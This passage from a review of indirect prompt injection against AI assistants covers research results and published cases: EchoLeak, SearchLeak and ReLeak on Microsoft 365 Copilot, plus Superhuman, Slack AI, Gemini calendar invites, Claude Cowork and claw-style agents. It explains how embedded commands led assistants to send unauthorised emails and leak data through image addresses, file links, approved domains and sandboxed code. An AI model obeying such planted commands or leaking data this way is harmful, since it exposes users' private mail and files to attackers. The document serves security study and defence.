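Success depended heavily on what the command asked for. A request for the password alone failed on every model except Llama-4. A request that left the password out succeeded 93% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a command asked for the password and one other detail, only GPT-3.5 Turbo (18.75% of cases) and Llama-4 (12.5%) leaked the password, though other models sometimes sent the other detail. More models leaked the password when the command asked for it along with two other details.

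Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the models' caution about passwords to safety training, which seems likely. In terms of contextual integrity, the models' behaviour depended mostly on the type of information and little on the recipient. A home address and a password were going to the same stranger, and the user had not approved sending either.

The researchers then added 32 tasks, for a total of 48, and tested GPT-4o alone. In most groups of tasks, attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 20%, which covers six models. Without added defences, GPT-4o's overall rate rose from 7.8% on the original 16 tasks to 11.4% on all 48.

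Attacks succeeded most often in tasks about account information, profiles and authentication, and security alerts. The researchers explain this by saying that looking up personal data and authorising things resembles what the attacker wants done. However, their paper is inconsistent about "Transactions and Insights", which was among the less susceptible groups, yet in their conclusion they give transaction queries as an example of data retrieval with higher success rates. Three of the group's six tasks involve totalling or summarising spending, while the others involve sending money, setting up a payment or following a landlord's notice. Because the tasks are so mixed, the group is poor evidence for or against the idea that retrieval is riskier.

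The scoring may also inflate the high success rate for account lookups. In an additional set of tests on more kinds of data, the published scoring code counts an item as leaked if it appears in the agent's output, whoever receives that output, so even a balance the user had asked to see would count. If the main tests used the same rule, some of the recorded leaks would be answers to the user's own request.

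One result supports the distinction between extra-tool and same-tool attacks. When, before starting a task, GPT-4o limited itself to the tools that task needed, the attack success rate on the 48 tasks fell from 11.4% to 1.0%, probably because few banking tasks involve sending email. With the same restriction, GPT-4o completed 50.0% of the original 16 legitimate tasks, down from 87.5%.

Newer models have replaced all six, and results from banking tasks may not apply to email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% in a public competition against 13 later models. The attacks and tasks were different, so the figures do not measure progress since 2025, but they are a reason not to quote 20% as a current estimate.

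### Tests on mail assistants in 2026

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested newer models on email. Their simulated assistant could send emails, but in each of 150 scenarios the user had asked for something that did not require sending one, such as a summary. Another model wrote messages designed to make sending an email look appropriate, and revised them after feedback on each failure. It had up to 15 attempts in each of three runs per scenario. The attack counted as successful if the assistant sent any email.

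Unrevised messages succeeded 0.67% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. With revision, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The researchers then tried the best messages, unchanged, on other models. Gemini 3 Pro sent an email in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%. The most common tactic in the successful messages was to falsely claim that the user had given permission. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the original message as a prompt injection but treated the revised one as the user's own instruction.

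These rates are high for recent models, but they are not leak rates, because an unauthorised reply that confirms a meeting may contain nothing private. The attacker also knew the assistant's instructions, which told it to send messages without asking the user. A product that shows users each message before sending it would give them a chance to stop it.

Another of their tests involved no deception. In 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded an outside contact's email and requested both an internal action that the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and a message to the outside contact that the user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. The agents were treating permission for the internal action as permission for the message too. When the user added that external messages needed her approval, the rate fell to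 zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and to 12% for GPT-5.2.

This is the best support for a modest version of the claim that leaking is part of normal function. Some agents contact outsiders without permission during ordinary office work. The rate varies greatly by model, and one sentence from the user prevents most of it.

### Will agents always fall for it?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between obeying attackers and refusing honest requests. They published the argument in May 2026 and revised it that November.

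It starts from the premise that whether an action is appropriate depends on its context, so separating instructions from data is not enough to judge it. The forwarded-email test supports this, because the colleague had real authority over one of the two requests. The 96.7% result is weaker support than it looks, because the false permissions arrived inside an email from someone else, and a model free of role confusion could have detected that the user had not given them. Some cases also need little judgement about context. For example, a summary for the user's own screen never requires an outgoing message, whatever the mail contains.

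The next premise is that an agent cannot verify everything it reads. Whatever it has not verified is only a claim, which an attacker may have written. Software can still check a good deal. It could look in the user's sent mail for a permission that she supposedly gave, require cryptographic proof of a sender's identity, or ask her. The researchers acknowledge such checks but reply that each covers only some claims, while attackers can always invent new contexts. That reply is weaker than it seems, because a defender needs to check only the claims that would permit a risky action, and refuse when the check fails. Some honest requests would fail too, which is the drawback the researchers have in mind.

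They then suppose that two situations can look identical to the agent even though the action is appropriate in only one. For example, a message in the office worker's mailbox says she agreed by phone that a new accountant should have her tax file. The mailbox would contain the same words whether she had agreed or an impostor had made it up. The researchers' argument depends mostly on this premise, and they say they have not proved it for every deployment. Their result covering all the checks an agent might have available assumes that at least one such pair still looks identical under each of them. If the assistant can ask the office worker and she answers correctly, it can tell these two situations apart.

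Let *p* be the probability that the agent forwards the file, given what it sees. Because it sees the same thing in both situations, *p* is the same in both. The attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the honest request fails with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them must be a half or more. An agent that always responds the same way to the same evidence will always get one of the two situations wrong.

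The proof is sound, but the agent can still avoid the attack by setting *p* to zero and refusing every request of this kind. Whether that is sensible depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each error does, which the theorem leaves out. Suppose 1 in 100 such requests is an attack, refusing a legitimate request does 1 unit of harm, and leaking a file does 1,000. Always sending then does an average of 10 units of harm per request, and always refusing does 0.99. Always refusing would make the assistant safe against this attack but less useful to people who really do have a new accountant.

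The researchers expect indistinguishable situations to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but their experiments suggest that many current failures are of a different kind. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated a limited job and a later request went beyond it. Without any record of earlier requests, the models carried out 29.9% to 36.2% of the excessive ones. After they had seen legitimate examples, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4, while all three still carried out at least 93% of the legitimate requests. If the models had been unable to tell the situations apart, refusing more of the excessive requests would have meant refusing more of the legitimate ones too.

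The researchers reasonably answer that real delegation is messier than their tests. An attacker could send harmless requests for a while to build up a misleading history. People also disagree about what is appropriate, and they rarely spell out the limits of what they delegate. An office worker who tells her assistant to deal with the accountant has not said whether that includes the tax file, so the assistant must guess or ask her.

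## How information leaves: the Microsoft 365 Copilot cases

In most of the examples so far, the assistant leaks data by sending an email, but an assistant that cannot send email can still leak data. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published three sets of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which private data left without Copilot sending any message. The data left when a browser loaded an image, when Microsoft's servers processed a saved file, and when Copilot ran a piece of code.

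### Leaking without a send button

An outlet is any way information can leave the user's systems. Sending a message is the obvious one. Loading a web address is another, but people overlook it because it looks like receiving information.

To show a page or an image, a browser has to request it from the computer that stores it. The request includes the address, which can hold more than the name of a website. If someone searches an online library catalogue for books about tomatoes, the word "tomatoes" often appears in the address of the results page, because that is how the search term reaches the library's computer. Whoever runs that computer can keep a record of every address that browsers request from it.

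An embedded command can turn this into a leak. Suppose the office worker's assistant has no tool for sending data, but it can include pictures in its answers. The stranger's command makes it add a picture from his website, with the supplier's account number in the picture's address. When her browser requests the picture, the account number reaches the stranger's records as part of the request, even if no picture comes back. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if someone opens it.

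Marketing companies have long used images in email to find out who opens their messages, and many mail programs block outside images for that reason. An image in an assistant's answer carries a similar risk, but users have less reason to be wary of it because the answer comes from their own software.

Web addresses are short compared with documents, so this method suits small, valuable items such as a security code or a salary. The request can come from the user's computer or from the servers of the company that runs the assistant, which can contact an outside address when they scan files or look up images.

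### Zero-click and one-click attacks

A zero-click attack on a mail assistant like Copilot needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant. The office worker doesn't have to open the stranger's message, follow a link or approve anything, but the message has no effect until one of her requests leads the assistant to fetch it. The term is therefore slightly misleading, because some zero-click attacks on phones work even when nobody is using the phone.

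A one-click attack needs one further action from the victim, usually opening a link. The victim may notice something odd before doing so, and her employer can warn staff about the risk. Whether an attack needs a click can depend on how the data leaves, because someone has to click a link, while the browser requests an image automatically.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found a zero-click flaw in Copilot in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim Labs withheld the details until 11 June, when Microsoft had dealt with the problem. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

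*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account. The attacker sent the victim an email, from any address, with a command embedded in it. When the victim later asked Copilot a question and its search picked out that email as relevant, the command entered Copilot's context. Aim Labs demonstrated the attack by email, though some later coverage, including The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, describes the commands as hidden in documents.

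Aim Labs first built a version of the attack that used a link, which the victim would have had to click. It then made the attack zero-click by replacing the link with an image, which the browser loaded automatically. Greshake and colleagues had already got Bing Chat to present a data-carrying link in 2023. Aim Labs' contribution was a complete attack that worked on a widely used office product without any mistake by the victim.

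The attack could take anything in Copilot's context. Ravia lists the whole chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mail, files and Teams chats, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than the whole mailbox. The office worker's question about the supplier's invoice would have put the budget at risk only if Copilot had fetched it to answer her or she had discussed it earlier in the same chat.

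Microsoft already filtered incoming text for embedded commands, removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and restricted the sites from which Copilot's page could load images. Aim Labs got past all three protections. Ravia writes that his team knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack, though keeping Copilot out of the mailbox would presumably have done so. He reports that the demonstration worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate. At the time, Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

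Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw found in a major AI application that caused concrete security damage. Ravia argues that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take only very limited data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also reported EchoLeak as a world first. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it, describing it in a blog post as an extended version of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products.

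They also disagreed about what to call it. Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for when untrusted text makes a model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. He compared the email to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to act for it, which is close to Hardy's confused deputy. He argued that a specific name helps people build specific defences, and gave the example of stack overflows, a type of memory error that got its own countermeasure after engineers distinguished it from the broader family of buffer overflows.

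Willison saw no need for a new term, because he thought the cause was the same as in every other prompt injection, that models cannot take into account where text came from. "Cannot" is a little strong, since role labels had at least a small effect in the experiments described earlier. But Willison is right that the cause was familiar, and Ravia himself classed EchoLeak as an indirect prompt injection. The new term does describe something a defender could look for, an outside email that refers to data it should have nothing to do with. Aim Security was also selling safeguards against scope violations, which Ravia's report recommends at the end.

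### SearchLeak

A year later, on 15 June 2026, the data security company Varonis published an attack that needed one click. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address that opened Copilot's search page for business customers. An attacker could send the link by email or any chat service. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched her data and put what it found into the address of an image. Her browser loaded the image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing passed the request to the attacker's server.

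In SearchLeak, clicking a link delivered the command, whereas in the early version of EchoLeak it would have sent the data out. The SearchLeak link contained text that Copilot took as the victim's search request. The data then left through an image without any further action by the victim.

Strictly speaking, this is not indirect prompt injection, since Copilot did not come across the command in a message it was reading for the user. Even a model that could reliably tell the office worker's words from a stranger's would have had little protection, because the software presented the stranger's words as her request.

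Ordinary advice about suspicious links would have helped only a little. The address belonged to Microsoft, so both a filter that checks a site's reputation and an employee trained to check its name would have let it through. Varonis advises users to be wary of Microsoft links that contain long strings of encoded text, and to report it if Copilot starts searching their mail unprompted. A victim might have seen Copilot working for a moment and then an odd-looking answer, but the data would already have been sent by then.

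An attacker could have used Copilot's search to reach anything the victim had permission to open, including email, calendar entries, meeting notes and files on SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services. This goes further than EchoLeak as Ravia described it, because the command determined what Copilot searched for, so the attack did not depend on what the victim's own question had retrieved. Varonis says such access could lead to stolen accounts and wider data theft. Its published demonstration took only the subject line of one email. That can still be serious, because some services put login codes in subject lines, and the codes often stay valid for several minutes.

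Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use, according to The Next Web. The researcher behind the work, Dolev Taler, had earlier used a similar one-click attack, called Reprompt, against the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Varonis writes that its staff were surprised that the method still worked in the business product, which is supposed to have stronger safeguards.

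### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, the EchoLeak team published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which presents them as a sequel, one year on. The team had become Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three attacks began with an email containing an embedded command. The victim did not have to open it. She only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question that led it to fetch the message, after which Copilot collected confidential data that she had permission to see. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three ways out for the data, and gives the date on which Microsoft closed each:

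| Outlet | What contacted the attacker's server | Catalogue number | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image in Copilot's answer | Bing, after the victim's browser loaded the image | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| A link in a file that Copilot created | Microsoft's background processing of stored files | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code that Copilot ran | The code itself | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

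SecurityLab's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026), a Russian news report, points out that the image outlet closely resembles SearchLeak's. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by the middle of June. Between 29 July and 20 August, Cato reported findings that included another attack in which Bing relayed the data, this time without a click. The June fix had evidently stopped the particular attack that Varonis found but left Bing usable as an outlet. Microsoft fixed this outlet last of the three ReLeak flaws, at least twelve weeks after Cato reported it.

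The file outlet is harder for a user to notice. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. In Cato's tests, it created a file containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers opened the link while processing the file, which sent the data out. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that these requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended, although nobody had opened the file. The office worker could therefore have read a good answer and closed the window before the data left.

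The most direct way to leak data was through code that Copilot ran. Copilot can write and run small Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave this sandbox, but Cato's researchers got a program inside it to send confidential data straight to an outside server.

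A customer who read the documentation would have had good reason not to expect data to leak through the code feature. SecurityLab adds that agents customers build with two other Microsoft tools, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, can use the same feature, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them. In August, Knight (2026) covered another sandbox problem from that year in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*. The article describes research by Rubrik Zero Labs in which a Word document enabled an escape from Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

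Cato's researchers directed AI agents to find the flaws. The agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. This makes it easier for both attackers and Microsoft to search systematically for weaknesses. According to Faisal, Microsoft's protections against embedded commands failed to block any of the three published attacks. This does not indicate how often the protections fail, because Cato published the attacks that worked, after a search in which Copilot refused at least some attempts.

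### Severity scores and victims

Press reports often compare such flaws by their Common Vulnerability Scoring System scores, which run from 0 to 10. The score reflects how difficult a flaw is to exploit, what the victim has to do and how much damage could follow. It does not measure how likely an attack is or show whether one has happened.

EchoLeak scored 9.3 (critical). SearchLeak scored 6.5 (medium), and The Next Web attributes the lower score to the click it required. The ReLeak code flaw scored 8.6 (high), up from an initial 7.4. SecurityLab could not confirm scores for the other two ReLeak flaws because their catalogue entries were reserved but not yet published when the news broke.

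Microsoft also assigns its own severity ratings, and it rated both SearchLeak and the ReLeak code flaw critical. The same flaw can therefore be medium in one system and critical in the other. The details are more useful than either label to a company deciding what to worry about. SearchLeak needed a click but could search everything the victim could open, while EchoLeak needed no click, but what it could take depended on what was already in Copilot's context.

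No one has reported a real victim of any of these attacks, but the statements about this come from different parties and are not equally strong. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak. According to The Next Web, Microsoft found no malicious use of SearchLeak. Cato says it knows of no customers affected by ReLeak. Faisal's article credits this last statement to Microsoft in its subheading but to Cato in the text.

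Microsoft is in a much better position to know, because it could search its records for the requests that reached the attacker. In all three ReLeak attacks, those requests came from a Microsoft service or from code running inside Copilot, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. An outside research team would depend mostly on victims coming forward. Cato's statement is therefore honest but weaker evidence than Microsoft's statements, although neither Ravia nor The Next Web explains how Microsoft checked.

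### Separate bugs or one weakness?

Microsoft treats each case as a software flaw that it has since repaired. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, the company describes SearchLeak as a command injection flaw that could let an attacker disclose information over a network. Command injection is a long-established class of bug in which software fails to neutralise special characters or words in its input. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak and ReLeak on its own servers and told customers they did not need to do anything.

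Cato's researchers see one recurring weakness, which is that Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. After ReLeak, they concluded that "too little progress has been made".

Both accounts fit part of the evidence. These attacks combine several flaws, one that lets a command in and others that let the data out, and fixing any one of them stops that particular attack. Varonis makes this point about SearchLeak, which had three components. Two were types of web flaw that security teams have known about for many years. Repairing such flaws is useful, and nothing published suggests that the original attacks still work.

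EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks began the same way, with Copilot acting on an email from outside the company. They differed mainly in how the data got out. Unrelated bugs should produce attacks that begin in different ways, so this pattern favours the researchers' account of the cause, at least for the zero-click attacks. SearchLeak fits that account less well, because its command arrived as a search request and the model had no obvious sign that the text came from a stranger.

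The researchers have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Cato sells products for securing AI applications and agents and a testing service for AI systems, and Varonis ends its report by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Microsoft catalogued and repaired the flaws, so this interest is no reason to doubt that they existed. But it does call for more caution about how the companies describe the wider danger, and about any suggestion that customers need an additional product. A list of flaws in Copilot does not show how often such a product stops attacks that its maker did not design, which a buyer would want to know.

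According to Faisal, as Copilot gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, each ability gave data a new way to leave. This pattern holds for files and code but fits images less well, because they provided an outlet in all three disclosures, from EchoLeak in 2025 to the last ReLeak fix in November 2026. Microsoft therefore had to deal with new outlets while the image outlet kept reopening.

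Copilot can show an image to make an answer clearer, save a file to spare the user some typing, and run a program to add up a spreadsheet. None of these abilities is meant for sending data to outsiders, so a designer who lists only the tools that send messages would miss all three. Asking the user to approve messages before they are sent would not have helped either. Copilot sent no email in any of these attacks, so the approval request would never have appeared.

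The office worker's employer could not have fixed these flaws itself, because Microsoft controls Bing, the file processing and the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft took between four and sixteen weeks from Cato's reports to fix the ReLeak flaws, and may have taken as long as five months to fix EchoLeak. The researchers kept the details private during that time, which protected customers from anyone who would have copied the attacks, but not from an attacker who had found the same flaws independently.

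## Other products, and attempts by real attackers

Researchers have got data out of many assistants besides Copilot. A product's setting largely determines who can attack it, because a stranger can send an email or a calendar invitation but usually can't post in a company's chat. Products also differ in what private data they hold and how it can leave:

| Setting and example | Who can put text before the assistant | Private data within its reach | Outlet in the demonstration |
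|---|---|---|---|
| Email client: Superhuman | Anyone who knows the user's address | The rest of the inbox | An image that loads automatically |
| Workplace chat: Slack AI | Anyone with an account in the same workspace | Private channels and messages | A link that the user has to click |
| Calendar: Google's Gemini | Anyone who can send an invitation | Mail and meetings | A web address, or a new calendar event |
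| File assistant: Claude Cowork | The author of a document the user uploads | Folders the user has connected | An upload to the attacker's own account |
| Personal agent: OpenClaw | The author of a document the agent reads | Files, passwords and connected services | Messages and files, in a simulation |

All of these are demonstrations by researchers. The evidence about criminals is thinner and comes mostly from companies that sell protection.

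### Email clients

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026, describes an attack on Superhuman, an email program that Grammarly had recently bought. When a user asked its AI assistant to summarise her recent mail, the assistant fetched the past hour's messages, including an unopened one with an embedded command. It followed the command and put text from the other messages into the address of an image, which leaked the text when her browser loaded the image, as in EchoLeak.

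PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of the AI features in other companies' software, reported that a single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails, even though the data had to fit in a web address. In another test, one answer leaked the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical messages. PromptArmor gives no success rate, so these results don't show how often such an attack would work.

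Superhuman allowed images only from approved sites. One of those sites belonged to Google and included a service that anyone can use to collect data, which the attacker could use to receive the emails. PromptArmor also found that the assistant's web search could open any address, which gave the attacker a second way to extract data.

The same image weakness was much less dangerous in Grammarly's writing assistant. It appeared to process only the user's open document and questions, so it would rarely process a stranger's text together with private data. Superhuman Go, a newer agent, read web pages and could search the user's mail. In PromptArmor's test, a user on a review site asked the agent whether anything in her email could help her respond to bad reviews. A command on the site made the agent leak financial figures from one of her messages.

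PromptArmor reported the first flaws on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday and released further fixes until 11 January, the day before publication. PromptArmor praised the response, and so did Willison in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*.

Not all other companies learned from the case. In April 2026, PromptArmor found that OpenAI's Codex could leak mail through the same Google service. Codex is a coding agent that OpenAI had extended to everyday office work. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a user who only asked for help reviewing her messages. Codex did not show her the text of the messages while it worked, so she had no chance to notice the command. The platform that handles such reports for OpenAI took just over three weeks to confirm the flaw, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor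 published its account on 21 May.

### Workplace chat

Slack AI answers questions using a company's chat messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on the version in use in August 2024. A user had saved an API key (a password that lets one program use another) in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an embedded command there.

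Slack AI searched all public channels, including those the user hadn't joined, so when she asked for her key, it retrieved both her message and the attacker's. It answered with a false error message and a link containing the key. Clicking the link would send the key to the attacker. The answer cited only her message as its source, so she would have struggled to work out what had happened.

According to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*, the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace and also needed her to click a link. This makes the attack harder than one by email, but a dishonest colleague or someone with a stolen account could still use it. Slack AI began reading uploaded files that month. PromptArmor warned that an outsider might then get a command in through a document an employee uploaded, though it had not tested this.

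Slack first told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient, because everyone in a workspace is meant to be able to see public channels. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key was in a private one. PromptArmor published its findings the next day, 20 August, and Slack released a fix the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack worked only in "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence "at this time" of unauthorised access to customer data.

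### Calendar invitations

A calendar invitation contains text written by its sender, and an assistant may read that text whenever the user asks about her day. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used invitations, emails and shared documents to attack Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They tested 14 attack scenarios on their own accounts. Some of these leaked emails and meeting details, while others deleted calendar events, streamed video of the user, or opened the windows and switched on the boiler in a researcher's home.

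The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Each rating combines a threat's impact with its likelihood, so the 73% does not measure how often attacks succeed. The impact score is the worst of the threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, and theft of emails counts as critical. The likelihood score is the average of six scores, including the equipment, expertise and preparation time the attacker needs. An attack that needs only a laptop and an email address therefore scores as likely even if no criminal has ever tried it. One of the three researchers works for SafeBreach, a security company.

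Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. By late June it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better filters for embedded commands. Nassi and colleagues estimate that defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google's statement thanked them but called their techniques "theoretical", although they had filmed the attacks working on Google's products.

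Brodt and colleagues list another calendar attack, from December 2025, in which sharing a document or an invitation was enough to make Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for companies, leak corporate data. In January 2026, SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reported one found by the security company Miggo. An invitation made Gemini summarise the victim's private meetings in a new calendar event, which leaked them to any outsider who could see the event. Google had dealt with the problem by the time the news appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

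### File assistants

An assistant that works on a user's files does not automatically receive mail from strangers, so an attacker usually has to get the user to supply a document or rely on the assistant finding one online.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file from the internet and asked Cowork to use it to analyse the documents. A command embedded in the file made Cowork upload a loan estimate from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account, without ever asking for approval. The estimate included financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

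The uploaded file was disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions that Claude follows to do a certain kind of job. The user wanted Cowork to follow it, so a rule against obeying instructions in documents would also have blocked the file's legitimate instructions. PromptArmor says the attack would also have worked with an ordinary document.

Cowork, Superhuman and Salesforce's customer service agent could all leak data through sites that their vendors had approved. Cowork ran its code in a restricted environment that blocked most outside sites but allowed Anthropic's own service. Superhuman had made a similar exception for Google. Willison describes the Salesforce case, from 2025, in which the list of approved sites still included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it themselves.

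PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, a small model. A different version, set in a software project, also worked on Opus 4.5, a more resistant model that Anthropic has since replaced. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product. Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it when Cowork came out.

Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison objected that ordinary users can't reasonably be expected to spot signs of prompt injection. He has a point, particularly since Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their computers. After PromptArmor's report, Anthropic began updating Cowork's restricted environment, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

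Willison also describes a May 2026 case involving Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Such a message could contain an externally hosted image, and opening the message could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

### Personal agents that read documents

Some agents run continuously on a user's computer, with lasting access to files, passwords and online services. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them: OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw. NemoClaw adds some separation between the agent's parts, and SeClaw adds a wider set of defences. The researchers ran the real agent software in isolated containers with simulated Google services, so no data could reach a real outsider.

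In 100 of the 406 tasks, an honest user asked the agent to read a file, email or document that contained an embedded command. The attack succeeded in the following share of those tasks:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 65% | 63% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67% | 62% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% | 17% | 23% |

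Most of the tasks tested whether the document could change what the agent decided or did, for example by making it report that an application was accepted when the record showed it was rejected. Only one of the five task types also involved leaking passwords or similar credentials, so these figures are not leak rates. They are also out of date, because newer models have replaced all five models tested, but the differences between them are still informative.

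Claude Opus 4.6 resisted attacks far better than the other models on OpenClaw and NemoClaw. SeClaw's defences helped both GPT models considerably, but attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro became more successful. Attacks on Claude also succeeded 6 percentage points more often, though with only 100 tasks this could easily be chance. Niu and colleagues attribute the Gemini result to SeClaw's more structured tools, whose required fields the model filled with real credentials it had previously withheld. That could explain extra leaks, but most of these tasks did not depend on credentials. One of SeClaw's defences used a separate model to screen incoming text. On the task types this defence was meant to protect, attacks succeeded only 6 percentage points less often than on OpenClaw.

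Another 146 tasks measured leaks more directly by planting marked credentials and checking where they turned up. Attack success rates ranged from 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw to 67.8% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. Some of these leaks were only copies in the agent's own logs, which put credentials at risk without necessarily giving them to anyone.

This was a test of general behaviour, so there was no single flaw for a vendor to fix. Most of the researchers work at universities, but a few work at Google DeepMind or at NVIDIA, which makes NemoClaw.

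### What criminals have tried

Criminals have also begun to write text for AI systems. The best-described case involving email is a phishing campaign that the email security company Barracuda reported on 7 October 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that each message contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient, which led to malicious software or the theft of login details, and an embedded command for the recipient's AI assistant, which could make it describe the email as genuine or urgent.

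The command was meant to falsify the summary and so make the email more convincing. Any theft would have come later, after the recipient opened the attachment, as in ordinary phishing, so the attack did not require the assistant to have access to private data or a way to send it out. An employee who had learned to distrust unexpected attachments might still trust a summary from her own assistant that described this one as important.

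Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email that told the assistant to add a false task to its summary. The task asked an employee to change a supplier's payment details, in order to redirect money. Barracuda added that embedded commands could make an assistant leak data, but described this only as a possibility. Mascellino's article names no victim and reports no data stolen through an assistant.

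Other hidden text is meant to get past a filter. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that Barracuda also counted more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless text that recipients couldn't see. The padding made the emails look ordinary to security software. It contained no instructions, so these emails should not be counted as prompt injections. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports a related attempt to stop AI tools from examining malicious code.

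In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites that tried to push AI agents into paying the attackers in cryptocurrency. The sites targeted agents that browse and spend money, and the attackers did not need access to anyone's email.

There is some evidence of criminals who want data. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) describes attackers who manipulate companies' AI tools to steal information, and reports malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails. Underhill reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. The emails show that someone made an attempt, and the tools show that criminals expect them to be useful, but neither establishes that an assistant leaked anyone's mail.

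Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They date the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone persuaded an AI agent to transfer $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. That person wrote to the agent directly, so the case was not indirect prompt injection, and it did not involve the theft of private data.

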